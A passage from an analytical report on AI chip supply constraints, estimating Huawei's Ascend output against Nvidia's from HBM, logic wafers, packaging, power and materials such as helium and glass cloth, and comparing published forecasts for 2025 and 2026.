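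| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Wafers and yields |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1.5 million | |

Epoch AI treats the sources of HBM separately because each chip works only with certain kinds. The Samsung stockpile is mostly HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, which worked in the 910C. The 950DT needs faster memory. It has four stacks, so the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 needs 24 gigabytes per stack. The 144-gigabyte version probably uses stacks of twelve DRAM dies, but CXMT is more likely to make stacks of eight.

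The figure of 240,000 is easy to reproduce. On the wafer path that Wang and colleagues estimate, and with Epoch AI's five-month lag, about 111,000 CXMT wafers contribute to chips finished in 2026. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. 111,000 wafers × 314 gigabytes = 35 million gigabytes
2. 75 percent of that for Huawei = 26 million gigabytes
3. XMC's output, a tenth of CXMT's and all for Huawei = 3.5 million gigabytes
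4. 29.6 million gigabytes ÷ 96 per chip = 308,000 packages
5. 308,000 × 0.8 = about 247,000 working chips

The estimates depend more on timing than on any other assumption. Epoch AI says its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM fell by a factor of four when it both used year-end wafer rates and allowed for the lag.

The late-2026 reports from The Standard and Downing cast doubt on CXMT's HBM volumes and suggest that even 240,000 chips is too high. With half the wafers and an overall yield of 20 percent, Huawei would get enough Chinese memory for about 100,000 chips. That would reduce the total from 1.5 million to 1.36 million, and with no Chinese HBM the total would be 1.26 million. The 2026 total is therefore not very sensitive to Chinese HBM output, the most doubtful part of the Chinese supply chain, but totals for later years will be.

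The smuggling estimates are much weaker, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It starts from two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly helped to smuggle HBM into China. It treats their revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled memory, converts that revenue to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80 percent of the memory to Huawei. Smuggled memory from 2025 accounts for 150,000 of the 430,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory in its 2025 chips and so saved part of its stockpile for 2026.

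Those 150,000 chips correspond to about $450 million of unusual revenue. But Chinese buyers typically pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. If the distributors charged $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would cover memory for only 50,000 chips. On the other hand, the method misses any smuggler whose accounts aren't public.

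Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from Huawei's reported shipping plans, not from a model of supply. Epoch AI points out that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is encouraging, but it partly compares two reports of Huawei's own plans.

### Why the 2025 forecast was so much lower

The published forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in which memory they include:

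| Forecast | Memory included | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
| AI Frontiers | Chinese HBM | about 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Chinese HBM, Huawei's share | 240,000 |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | Chinese and foreign HBM, slower memory | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI nearly agrees with Patel and colleagues about Chinese HBM. Its full estimate is about 1.2 million chips higher because it adds 750,000 chips with slower memory and 510,000 with foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling in their forecast and wrote that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would make 990,000 without any foreign HBM, just under a million, and three-quarters of those would use the slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed.

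The forecast correctly identified the binding constraint, but that constraint also gave Huawei a strong reason to design a chip without HBM. A model that assumes a fixed recipe will therefore tend to be most wrong when it predicts a severe shortage, because that is when companies try hardest to change the recipe. German manufacturers whose equipment needed ball bearings did the same in 1943.

A model can allow for this by giving each chip design its own recipe and adding up the results, as Epoch AI does, but the analyst still has to guess which designs are possible. An outsider in September 2025 might reasonably have included a chip with slower memory, but would have had little basis for estimating its volume at 750,000, so a range from zero to a million might have been more appropriate.

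Chip counts also leave out differences in memory bandwidth. The 950PR has half as much as the 910C and 40 percent as much as the 950DT. By Epoch AI's numbers, 950PRs make up half of Huawei's chips but less than a third of their combined bandwidth. Epoch AI's total is 5.5 times the midpoint of the older forecast in chips and 4.4 times in bandwidth. Substitution therefore makes the older forecast look somewhat worse than it was, but most of the difference remains.

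### Huawei and Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000, or less than 4 percent as much, and Epoch AI thinks the share could be at most 6 percent. The gap looks very different if some of Huawei's memory is left out. The 950PR and 950DT both count as about half an H100, which gives these results:

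| Huawei chips counted | Number | H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 26 |
| Without foreign HBM | 990,000 | 500,000 | 46 |
| With Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 | 190 |

The first row describes what Huawei can sell in 2026. The second is closer to what China could sustain after its stockpiles run out, if Huawei keeps making the 950PR. Epoch AI uses the third row for its long-term comparison because Huawei's most capable chips need HBM. The gap of nearly 200 times leaves out five-sixths of Huawei's chips, so quoting it without saying so will mislead readers about 2026.

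To explain the gap, Epoch AI splits it into two parts that multiply together:

gap in computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

Usable HBM depends on how many wafers each side's suppliers devote to it and how much of the memory ends up in working chips. Computing power per gigabyte depends on the design of the chips and the process that makes their logic. The same split works for memory bandwidth:

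| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Huawei's memory supply improves much faster than Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028, but the gap in total computing power only halves, because Nvidia moves to much faster chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2028 output from Chinese HBM at around a million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

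Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main problem starts to shift from memory supply towards the performance of each chip. The share of the gap explained by usable HBM does fall, from 81 percent in 2026 to 52 percent in 2028, but memory is still the largest factor. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

Such a split explains why Huawei produces less than Nvidia, but it doesn't identify the binding constraint, which is the input Huawei would need more of to increase production. Epoch AI's model assumes that HBM is still that input in 2028, so extra HBM stacks would let Huawei make more chips. Extra logic dies would not, unless Huawei redesigned its chips to use more of them with each gigabyte of HBM.

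Nvidia's rising computing power per gigabyte is also partly a response to its own memory shortage. According to early reports, its Rubin Ultra chip would have a terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI uses 256 gigabytes in its model. If the chip had 512 gigabytes and the same arithmetic speed, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many chips. Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would fall from about 9 times to 4.5 times, and the total gap from 100 times to about 50 times, assuming Nvidia made only this chip.

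Huawei reaches 1.4 percent of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, compared with about 0.5 and 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's in 2026, so the bandwidth gap that year comes entirely from Huawei having less memory. Which comparison matters more depends on how much of the chips' work is decode.

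### Allocation and smuggling

The comparison with Nvidia also depends on how each country's chip designers divide up the memory. In Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 65 percent by 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for it. If Huawei got 50 percent that year, its output would be a fifth lower than estimated, and Nvidia's would be about 125 times as large. If Huawei got all of it, Nvidia's output would be about 68 times as large.

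For China as a whole, the allocation matters much less, because the memory Huawei loses goes to other Chinese designers. Huawei's figure also understates national output. All the Chinese HBM in the 2026 calculation would be enough for around 310,000 chips like the 950DT.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia gets 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028. If Nvidia kept its 52 percent in 2028, its lead over Huawei would grow from about 100 times to 118 times. These uncertainties are large in absolute terms, but Epoch AI finds that the lead in 2028 stays above 20 times even at the extremes of its intervals.

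A large increase in smuggling would matter more. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise from just under 1 million to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling that much implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte.

That scenario might also run into a shortage of logic. Supplying 11 million H100-equivalents would take about 11 million Ascend 960s, the successor to the 950. Huawei plans to double the 950's performance on the same SMIC process, so the 960 may need about twice as much logic silicon, or four 400-square-millimetre dies. With an 80 percent packaging yield, Huawei would need 55 million working dies, which would take 56,000 to 92,000 wafers a month, depending on which of the two defect densities is right. Patel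 and colleagues expected SMIC to have 80,000 advanced wafers a month for all its customers in 2027. Without Huawei's own fabs, logic could well limit production before Huawei had used all the smuggled memory.

By 2030, Chinese memory makers could relax the constraint themselves. Epoch AI describes an optimistic case in which they start 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of that year and use 30 percent of them for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI says this calculation is far rougher than its others, partly because Huawei has published no specifications for the chip it would make.

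### What American companies design

If American capacity means whatever American companies design and sell, Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents are a minimum for 2026, because Google, AMD and others also design large numbers of AI chips. A crude upper estimate comes from Nvidia's share of the world's HBM, which is 52 percent. If other American designers used all the rest and got as much computing power per gigabyte as Nvidia does, the total would be 23 ÷ 0.52, or about 44 million. The true figure is probably well below that, because other designers' chips generally have less computing power per gigabyte and some of the HBM goes elsewhere.

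Memory seems to limit this output as well. Nvidia is considering less memory for its next flagship. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, also expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*. He benefits from high memory prices and may want customers to sign long contracts, but his company is also spending heavily on new capacity. Epoch AI's Nvidia figure can't serve as evidence of a memory limit, because Epoch AI derives it from the supply of HBM and so already assumes that HBM is scarce.

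### What the United States can make at home

The territorial estimate is very different, because the United States has some of the steps and lacks others:

| Step | Position in late 2026 | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona | 3-nanometre production in the second half of 2027 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and Amkor are building plants in Arizona | Amkor's second phase complete by the end of 2029 |
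| HBM stacking | None | SK Hynix production in Indiana from the third quarter of 2029 |
| DRAM wafers for Indiana's HBM | South Korea will supply them | No date for an American source |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has produced 4-nanometre chips in high volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Nvidia uses a process of this class for Blackwell. TSMC doesn't publish the fab's capacity and says only that the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month.

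A modest number of wafers would be enough for many AI chips. A wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 60 percent of them worked, one wafer would provide enough dies for 19 Blackwells, which use two each. At that rate, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.6 million Blackwells a year before packaging losses, more than three-quarters of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make worldwide in 2026.

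Other customers already use much of the fab's capacity. Apple says it is producing more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, GeekRadar reports. If 80 percent of the dies work, that would take about 8,000 wafers a month for an average die of 50 square millimetres, or 16,000 for an average die of 100 square millimetres. In a mobilisation, the government could ask TSMC to give these wafers to Nvidia, much as SMIC could move wafers from phone processors to Ascends.

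TSMC's Arizona fabs are also a generation behind Nvidia's newest designs. Rubin, which Nvidia began making in 2026, uses a 3-nanometre process. TSMC aims to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company planned to move equipment into that fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. The third fab should offer TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process by the end of the decade, but Nvidia's Feynman chips should need it in 2028. An American supply chain would therefore have to make older chips for the next few years.

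Announced plans are much larger than current production. The Department of Commerce (2026) lists 12 fabs and packaging plants for TSMC's $265 billion investment, but only one of them was making chips in volume in December 2026.

Packaging is much further behind than logic. TSMC told a conference in April 2026 that it had begun early construction of its first packaging plant in Phoenix, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until plants like this open, many dies made in Arizona have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. In 2025, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* described American-made chips going to a plant in Taiwan owned by Amkor, an American packaging company.

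Amkor is building its own campus in Arizona, where TSMC will buy packaging and testing under a ten-year agreement. Amkor says customers have already committed to more than the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom planned for the first phase, and it will add another 60,000 in a second phase. The cleanroom area can't be converted into a number of AI chips because the campus will also package other products. Intel already does some advanced packaging in New Mexico, but a designer would have to adapt a chip made for TSMC's process before Intel could package it.

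The step that is missing altogether is HBM. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix breaks ground on the first HBM plant in the US* reported in August 2026 that nobody assembled HBM in the country. On the strictest territorial measure, the number of HBM-based AI chips that the United States could make in late 2026 is therefore zero, however many wafers Arizona produces:

min(millions of packages from logic, 0 from HBM, a small number from packaging) = 0

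New packaging plants alone would not change this result for a country that had lost both Taiwanese and South Korean supply. They would help a great deal if South Korean memory kept arriving while Taiwan was cut off, because packaging would then be the binding constraint. An American stockpile of HBM would allow some production for as long as it lasted, as China's did.

SK Hynix's Indiana plant will only partly fill the gap. It will stack and test HBM, but the DRAM wafers will come from South Korea. The base dies could come from South Korea, Taiwan or the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. Production should start about a year later than SK Hynix originally planned. Kwak expects the plant eventually to handle hundreds of thousands of wafers a year. At SK Hynix's reported yield, an HBM3 wafer would provide about 900 gigabytes. If the plant handled 200,000 wafers a year with that output,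 it could supply around 700,000 AI chips with 256 gigabytes each, before packaging losses. If wafers stopped arriving from South Korea, that number would fall to zero again.

A fully American supply would also need DRAM wafers from a company such as Micron. Micron plans to spend more than $250 billion on American fabs and technology by 2035 and wants to eventually make 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026). That target covers all DRAM, so it doesn't show how much HBM Micron would make in the United States, or when.

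The estimate of zero also assumes that every AI chip needs HBM, the same assumption that made the 2025 forecast for Huawei too low. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses graphics memory instead. If the United States were cut off from Asia, it could make similar chips from Arizona dies and ordinary DRAM from domestic fabs. These chips don't need an interposer, so making them would also avoid much of the packaging shortage. The number it could make would depend on how much suitable memory American fabs could produce and how quickly designers could adapt to it, and neither figure is public.

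## Electricity, materials and the time it takes to add capacity

The claim that energy limits AI chips can refer to a shortage of electricity for fabs, which would limit how many chips a country can make, or for data centres, which would limit how many it can use. A shortage at data centres affects chip production only indirectly. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study of the chip shortage by the Washington think tank CNAS, AI companies that expect to run short of power order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

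### Electricity for fabs

An EUV tool uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*. A gigawatt-hour is an amount of energy, while a gigawatt is the rate at which something uses energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so the tool's average rate is

10.2 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.0012 gigawatts, or 1.2 megawatts

Press reports often confuse gigawatts with gigawatt-hours. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools* gives the same rate for current tools, 1,170 kilowatts, but says that all fabs with EUV tools will consume "54,000 gigawatts" by 2030. That would be about 19 times the world's average rate of electricity use in 2021. TechInsights forecast 54,000 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts.

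TechInsights expects 59 fabs to have EUV tools by then, so each would use about 104 megawatts on average. OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The data centre could use as much electricity as 11 or 12 of these fabs.

The electricity needed to make chips is also small compared with what the chips later use. On Patel's estimate of 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt of AI chips, the calculation is:

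1. 3.5 tools × 1.17 megawatts = 4.1 megawatts
2. EUV tools use about 11 percent of a fab's electricity, so the fabs use 4.1 ÷ 0.11 = 37 megawatts

Fabs would therefore use 37 megawatts for a year to make chips that need up to 1,000 megawatts for as long as they run. The fabs' figure is probably higher, because memory fabs use EUV for fewer layers and so consume more electricity per EUV tool. But even three times as much, 111 megawatts, would be only about a ninth of the chips' maximum.

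SMIC has no EUV tools, so the calculation doesn't apply to it directly. But if its advanced lines used as much electricity as five average EUV fabs, they would need only about half a gigawatt. A country that can power large AI data centres can almost certainly power its fabs, though a particular site may have to wait for a grid connection.

### Converting chips into gigawatts

To compare a year's chips with the power available for them, an analyst has to express both in gigawatts:

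data-centre power = number of chips × rated power per chip × overhead

A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw continuously. The overhead factor covers the rest of the servers, networking, cooling and losses in the building. Epoch AI uses a factor of 2.5, based on a data centre full of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. It estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts.

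Leaving out the overhead causes large errors. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Overhead probably explains most of the gap between that figure and 30 gigawatts. If total power is 2.5 times chip power, a total of 30 gigawatts means 12 gigawatts for the chips alone.

The same method works for a single year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. If their average rated power is 1.4 kilowatts, they need

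5.9 million × 1.4 kilowatts × 2.5 ≈ 21 gigawatts

*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, forecasts that American data centres will add 21 gigawatts in 2026. This matches the chip-based estimate partly by luck, because some of Nvidia's chips go abroad, other designers' chips also need power, and some data centres aren't for AI. Epoch AI elsewhere puts the overhead at roughly two, which would reduce the chip-based estimate to 17 gigawatts. Chip supply and data-centre power are therefore too close for this calculation to show which one limits the United States.

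Analysts can also estimate computing power from the power capacity of data centres. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, which had disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres.

### What abundant power can and cannot do

The amount of computing that a country can run depends on whichever is scarcer:

usable computing = min(chips × speed per chip, power × speed per unit of power)

Abundant electricity raises only the number of chips a country can power. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as an American one for the same work, a country with plenty of electricity can supply it, and the only disadvantage is a higher electricity bill. Once every available chip is running, however, more power adds almost no computing capacity. Operators can run chips slightly faster or keep old ones in service longer, but any larger increase requires more chips.

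Electricity does not seem to limit China's AI computing. If each of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 needs 3 kilowatts, including overhead, together they would need 4.5 gigawatts. That is less than New Zealand's peak demand of 7 gigawatts, and China could supply it many times over. But the chips would still have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output. Extra electricity would not change that, so in linear programming terms, the shadow price of power for Chinese AI computing is close to zero. SMIC's Zhao Haijun said in November 2026 that power supply was not affecting demand for AI, according to *中芯國際聯合CEO趙海軍開金口 示警2027年半導體產能緊缺* in Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

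Power is much scarcer in the United States, although chips have recently become the tighter limit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the American grid gains barely 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, which must serve factories and fabs as well as data centres. They expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027 and data centres' annual additions to rise to 84 gigawatts by 2030. Gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive.

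But data-centre companies can work around a power shortage. They can generate electricity on site with fuel cells and gas engines, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect this to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Some companies also accept less reliable power. Many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and aim to run only 99 percent of the time, which allows more than three days of downtime a year. More efficient chips provide more computing per gigawatt. Bengio and colleagues think that energy is unlikely to stop the growth of AI computing before 2030. Chipmakers have fewer options when they run short of capacity. CNAS found that long-term contracts often leave no extra logic or memory capacity for sale at any price.

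### Helium and glass cloth

A chip also needs many materials that the usual three-input calculation leaves out. Two of them ran short in 2026, with different results.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. Early in 2026, war in the Gulf cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of world supply. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported in March that prices had risen by 40 to 100 percent. Taiwan looked especially exposed because Qatar had provided nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent in 2021, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

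If Taiwan could not have replaced that helium, its chip output should have fallen sharply once stocks ran out, but TSMC's revenue was 16 percent higher in dollars in the third quarter than in the second, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. Higher prices can also raise revenue, but an increase that large would be surprising if a lack of helium had stopped production lines. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plants shutting down. However, one American chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

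Helium therefore seems to have raised costs without stopping production. Chipmakers rarely replaced it with other gases, because the alternatives are poor. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted by Marketplace. Chipmakers instead found helium elsewhere. By July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). SK Hynix said it had enough stock and a variety of suppliers. Chipmakers can probably also outbid most other users, since helium is a small part of a chip's cost.

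The shortage of glass cloth was more serious. AI chip packages sit on a small circuit board called a substrate, and a glass cloth called T-glass keeps the substrate from warping as the chip heats up. One Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Prices understated the shortage. By March 2026 they had risen by only 20 to 30 percent, but the wait for copper-clad laminates made with such cloth had grown from 8–10 weeks to more than 20, and some suppliers had stopped giving delivery dates.

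In August, Japanese laminate makers said a lack of glass cloth might slow their sales growth, according to Toyo Keizai, which calls the cloth a bottleneck for advanced chips. So the shortage limited quantities for at least some buyers, but it is less clear whether the shortage reduced the total number of AI chips. Nvidia approached Nittobo directly to secure supplies, and Jensen Huang said his company had everything it needed. If he was right, the shortage mostly hurt smaller chip designers and makers of other electronics.

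Nittobo's share also depends on whether we count all capacity or only the capacity buyers will accept. ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"* cites estimates by the research firm Prismark that put Nittobo's capacity at 500,000 square metres and its rivals' combined capacity at 300,000 to 350,000. That gives Nittobo only about 60 percent, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon insist on its cloth because the rivals' technology is weaker. Prismark expects the shortage of Nittobo's product to get worse in 2028, although supply across the market could improve if the large buyers approved other suppliers. Two of the rivals are Chinese, so China would have some domestic supply if it lost access to Nittobo's cloth, though probably of lower quality.

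### How quickly capacity can grow

Chipmakers can increase output slightly from their existing fabs. CNAS reports that TSMC has run its 3-nanometre lines at or above 100 percent of planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. 聯合新聞網's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成* reports that SMIC cut back on wafers for engineering and research in the third quarter of 2026 to meet urgent orders, which helped raise its utilisation to 97.3 percent. Neither method can add much more output, and both have later drawbacks, since machines eventually need maintenance and research wafers help improve yields.

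Converting existing lines takes longer but can add much more capacity. Global Times reports that Samsung plans to raise output at one of its plants in Xi'an, China, from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year by converting older lines to a newer process and installing extra equipment in the same buildings. The net gain will be less than 40,000 wafers a month because the converted lines will stop making the older product. The wafers are for flash memory, which is used for storage, so the plan doesn't show that a fab could switch to AI processors as quickly. The closest equivalents for AI chips are moving wafers from phone processors to AI dies and converting DRAM lines to HBM.

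CNAS estimates that building a new fab takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, while Bengio and colleagues estimate three to five. Cleanrooms are one of the main reasons it takes so long, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip and the building has to keep the air almost free of dust. Memory makers and TSMC also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which still limits output in 2026.

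Chipmaking equipment can take almost as long to arrive. SMIC said in November 2026 that some orders were taking more than 24 months, according to 24-ore's *SMIC*, an Albanian summary of a Reuters report. A company can order equipment while the building is going up, so the slower of the two determines the wait:

time to first chips = max(construction, equipment delivery) + installation and testing + production

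Equipment delays matter most to companies that already have cleanroom space. Suppose construction takes 30 months, equipment delivery 24, installation and testing 6, and production 5. A company that orders equipment when it starts building would get its first chips after 41 months, and faster delivery would make no difference. A company with an empty cleanroom would wait 35 months, and every month saved on delivery would bring its chips a month closer.

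Zhao said that the longer deliveries would not affect SMIC's expansion plans for 2026. This is to be expected, since the machines it installed in 2026 were mostly ordered long before. On the same assumptions, an order placed in December 2026 with a 24-month wait would produce its first chips in November 2029. In the third quarter, SMIC added capacity for 20,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, or about 8,900 12-inch wafers, but it didn't say how much of it was for advanced chips.

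Chinese equipment may arrive sooner, but Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that late component deliveries could hold up its makers' record orders.

The following timetable, counted from the end of 2026, shows roughly how each input could grow:

| Input | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Wafers moved from phones and other products | Fabs already under construction | Fabs started in 2027 |
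| HBM | Better yields, and DRAM lines converted with equipment in stock | More stacking lines and DRAM fabs already under construction | New DRAM fabs |
| Advanced packaging | More machines in existing buildings | Several times current capacity, if demand justifies it | New plants in more countries |
| Lithography tools | Deliveries already scheduled | A modest rise in ASML's output | About 100 EUV tools a year, and perhaps Chinese immersion tools in volume |
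| Glass cloth | Nittobo's first new capacity, from mid-2027 | Most of Nittobo's planned expansion | Rival suppliers, if buyers approve them |
| Data-centre power | On-site generators already on order | More on-site power and some new gas plants | New power plants and grid connections |

The glass-cloth row relies partly on *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026), which gives fiscal 2029 as the date for reaching 3.6 times fiscal 2025 capacity. As in wartime industry, nearly all first-year growth comes from equipment that companies already have or have ordered.

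China's maximum AI chip output could rise quickly if CXMT can convert its DRAM lines to HBM with the equipment it has stockpiled. But the much larger output that Wang and colleagues forecast for 2028 will probably depend on machines CXMT still has to obtain.

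## Evidence from teardowns, company records, prices and workarounds

Outsiders can't inspect the wafer counts and yields behind most of these forecasts, but they can use laboratory teardowns of finished chips, companies' sales reports, and the higher prices buyers pay for whatever is scarce. This evidence can test an estimate of total output, as serial numbers did for German tanks in the Second World War, and help identify the scarce input.

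### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). In September, Patel and colleagues put the number at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

The estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that a congressman asked Kessler whether an earlier figure of 200,000 from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascends would be at or below 200,000. Patel and colleagues counted the chips that Huawei shipped, including those with dies from TSMC. If Kessler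 meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, both figures could be right. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the shipments that Patel and colleagues estimate would have needed these dies:

1. In 2024, 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs with one die each: 507,000 ÷ 0.8 = at least 630,000 dies
2. In 2025, 653,000 910Cs with two dies each and 152,000 other chips: (1,306,000 + 152,000) ÷ 0.8 = 1.8 million dies

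The total is about 2.5 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 chips in 2025 without any dies from SMIC.

But 200,000 still seems too low an estimate of what SMIC could make. Making that many 910Cs would take 500,000 working dies. With a die yield of 18 to 40 percent, SMIC would have to start only 1,300 to 3,000 wafers a month, at most 7 percent of its estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues rejected the official figure on similar grounds. That figure makes sense only if officials expected much lower yields, or thought SMIC would keep nearly all its advanced wafers for phone processors.

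Sales data provide the best check on the total. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, the research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. IDC's figure for Cambricon is 116,000, within about 1 percent of the 117,436 units Cambricon reported selling. This match gives some support to IDC's figures, though IDC may have used Cambricon's own accounts, and Huawei publishes no comparable figure.

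Nvidia had given the US government a higher estimate. The Wire China reviewed a report in which Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia took its figures from SemiAnalysis, the think tank CSIS and several banks and did no new modelling, so its report isn't a separate check on their estimates.

National totals depend even more on which chips are counted. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end AI accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, but IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese companies that year. DIGITIMES probably left out many of the weaker chips that IDC included.

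| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascends |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascends produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| IDC | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped |
| Nvidia | 1 million | Huawei AI chips sold, from others' estimates |
| DIGITIMES | About 900,000 | High-end accelerators from all Chinese companies |
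| IDC | 1.65 million | Accelerator cards from all Chinese companies |

Some published comparisons confuse these figures. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the similar range SemiAnalysis had published was for 2026. McGuire therefore treated 800,000 chips as an extreme assumption, twice the highest public estimate, when SemiAnalysis had estimated almost exactly that number. His main conclusion still holds, because even with 800,000 chips Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

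The American government's view also changed quickly. In December 2025 it decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to a report cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the decision took into account an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with a reported Huawei plan for 600,000. At a 70 percent packaging yield, three million 910Cs would need about 34 million HBM stacks, several times what China could make or had in stock. But the dies in Grunewald's median estimate would be enough for 3.3 million 910Cs, so officials may have considered only the supply of logic dies. They used a low figure while defending export controls and a high one while relaxing them, which is a reason to give little weight to either.

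### What teardowns found

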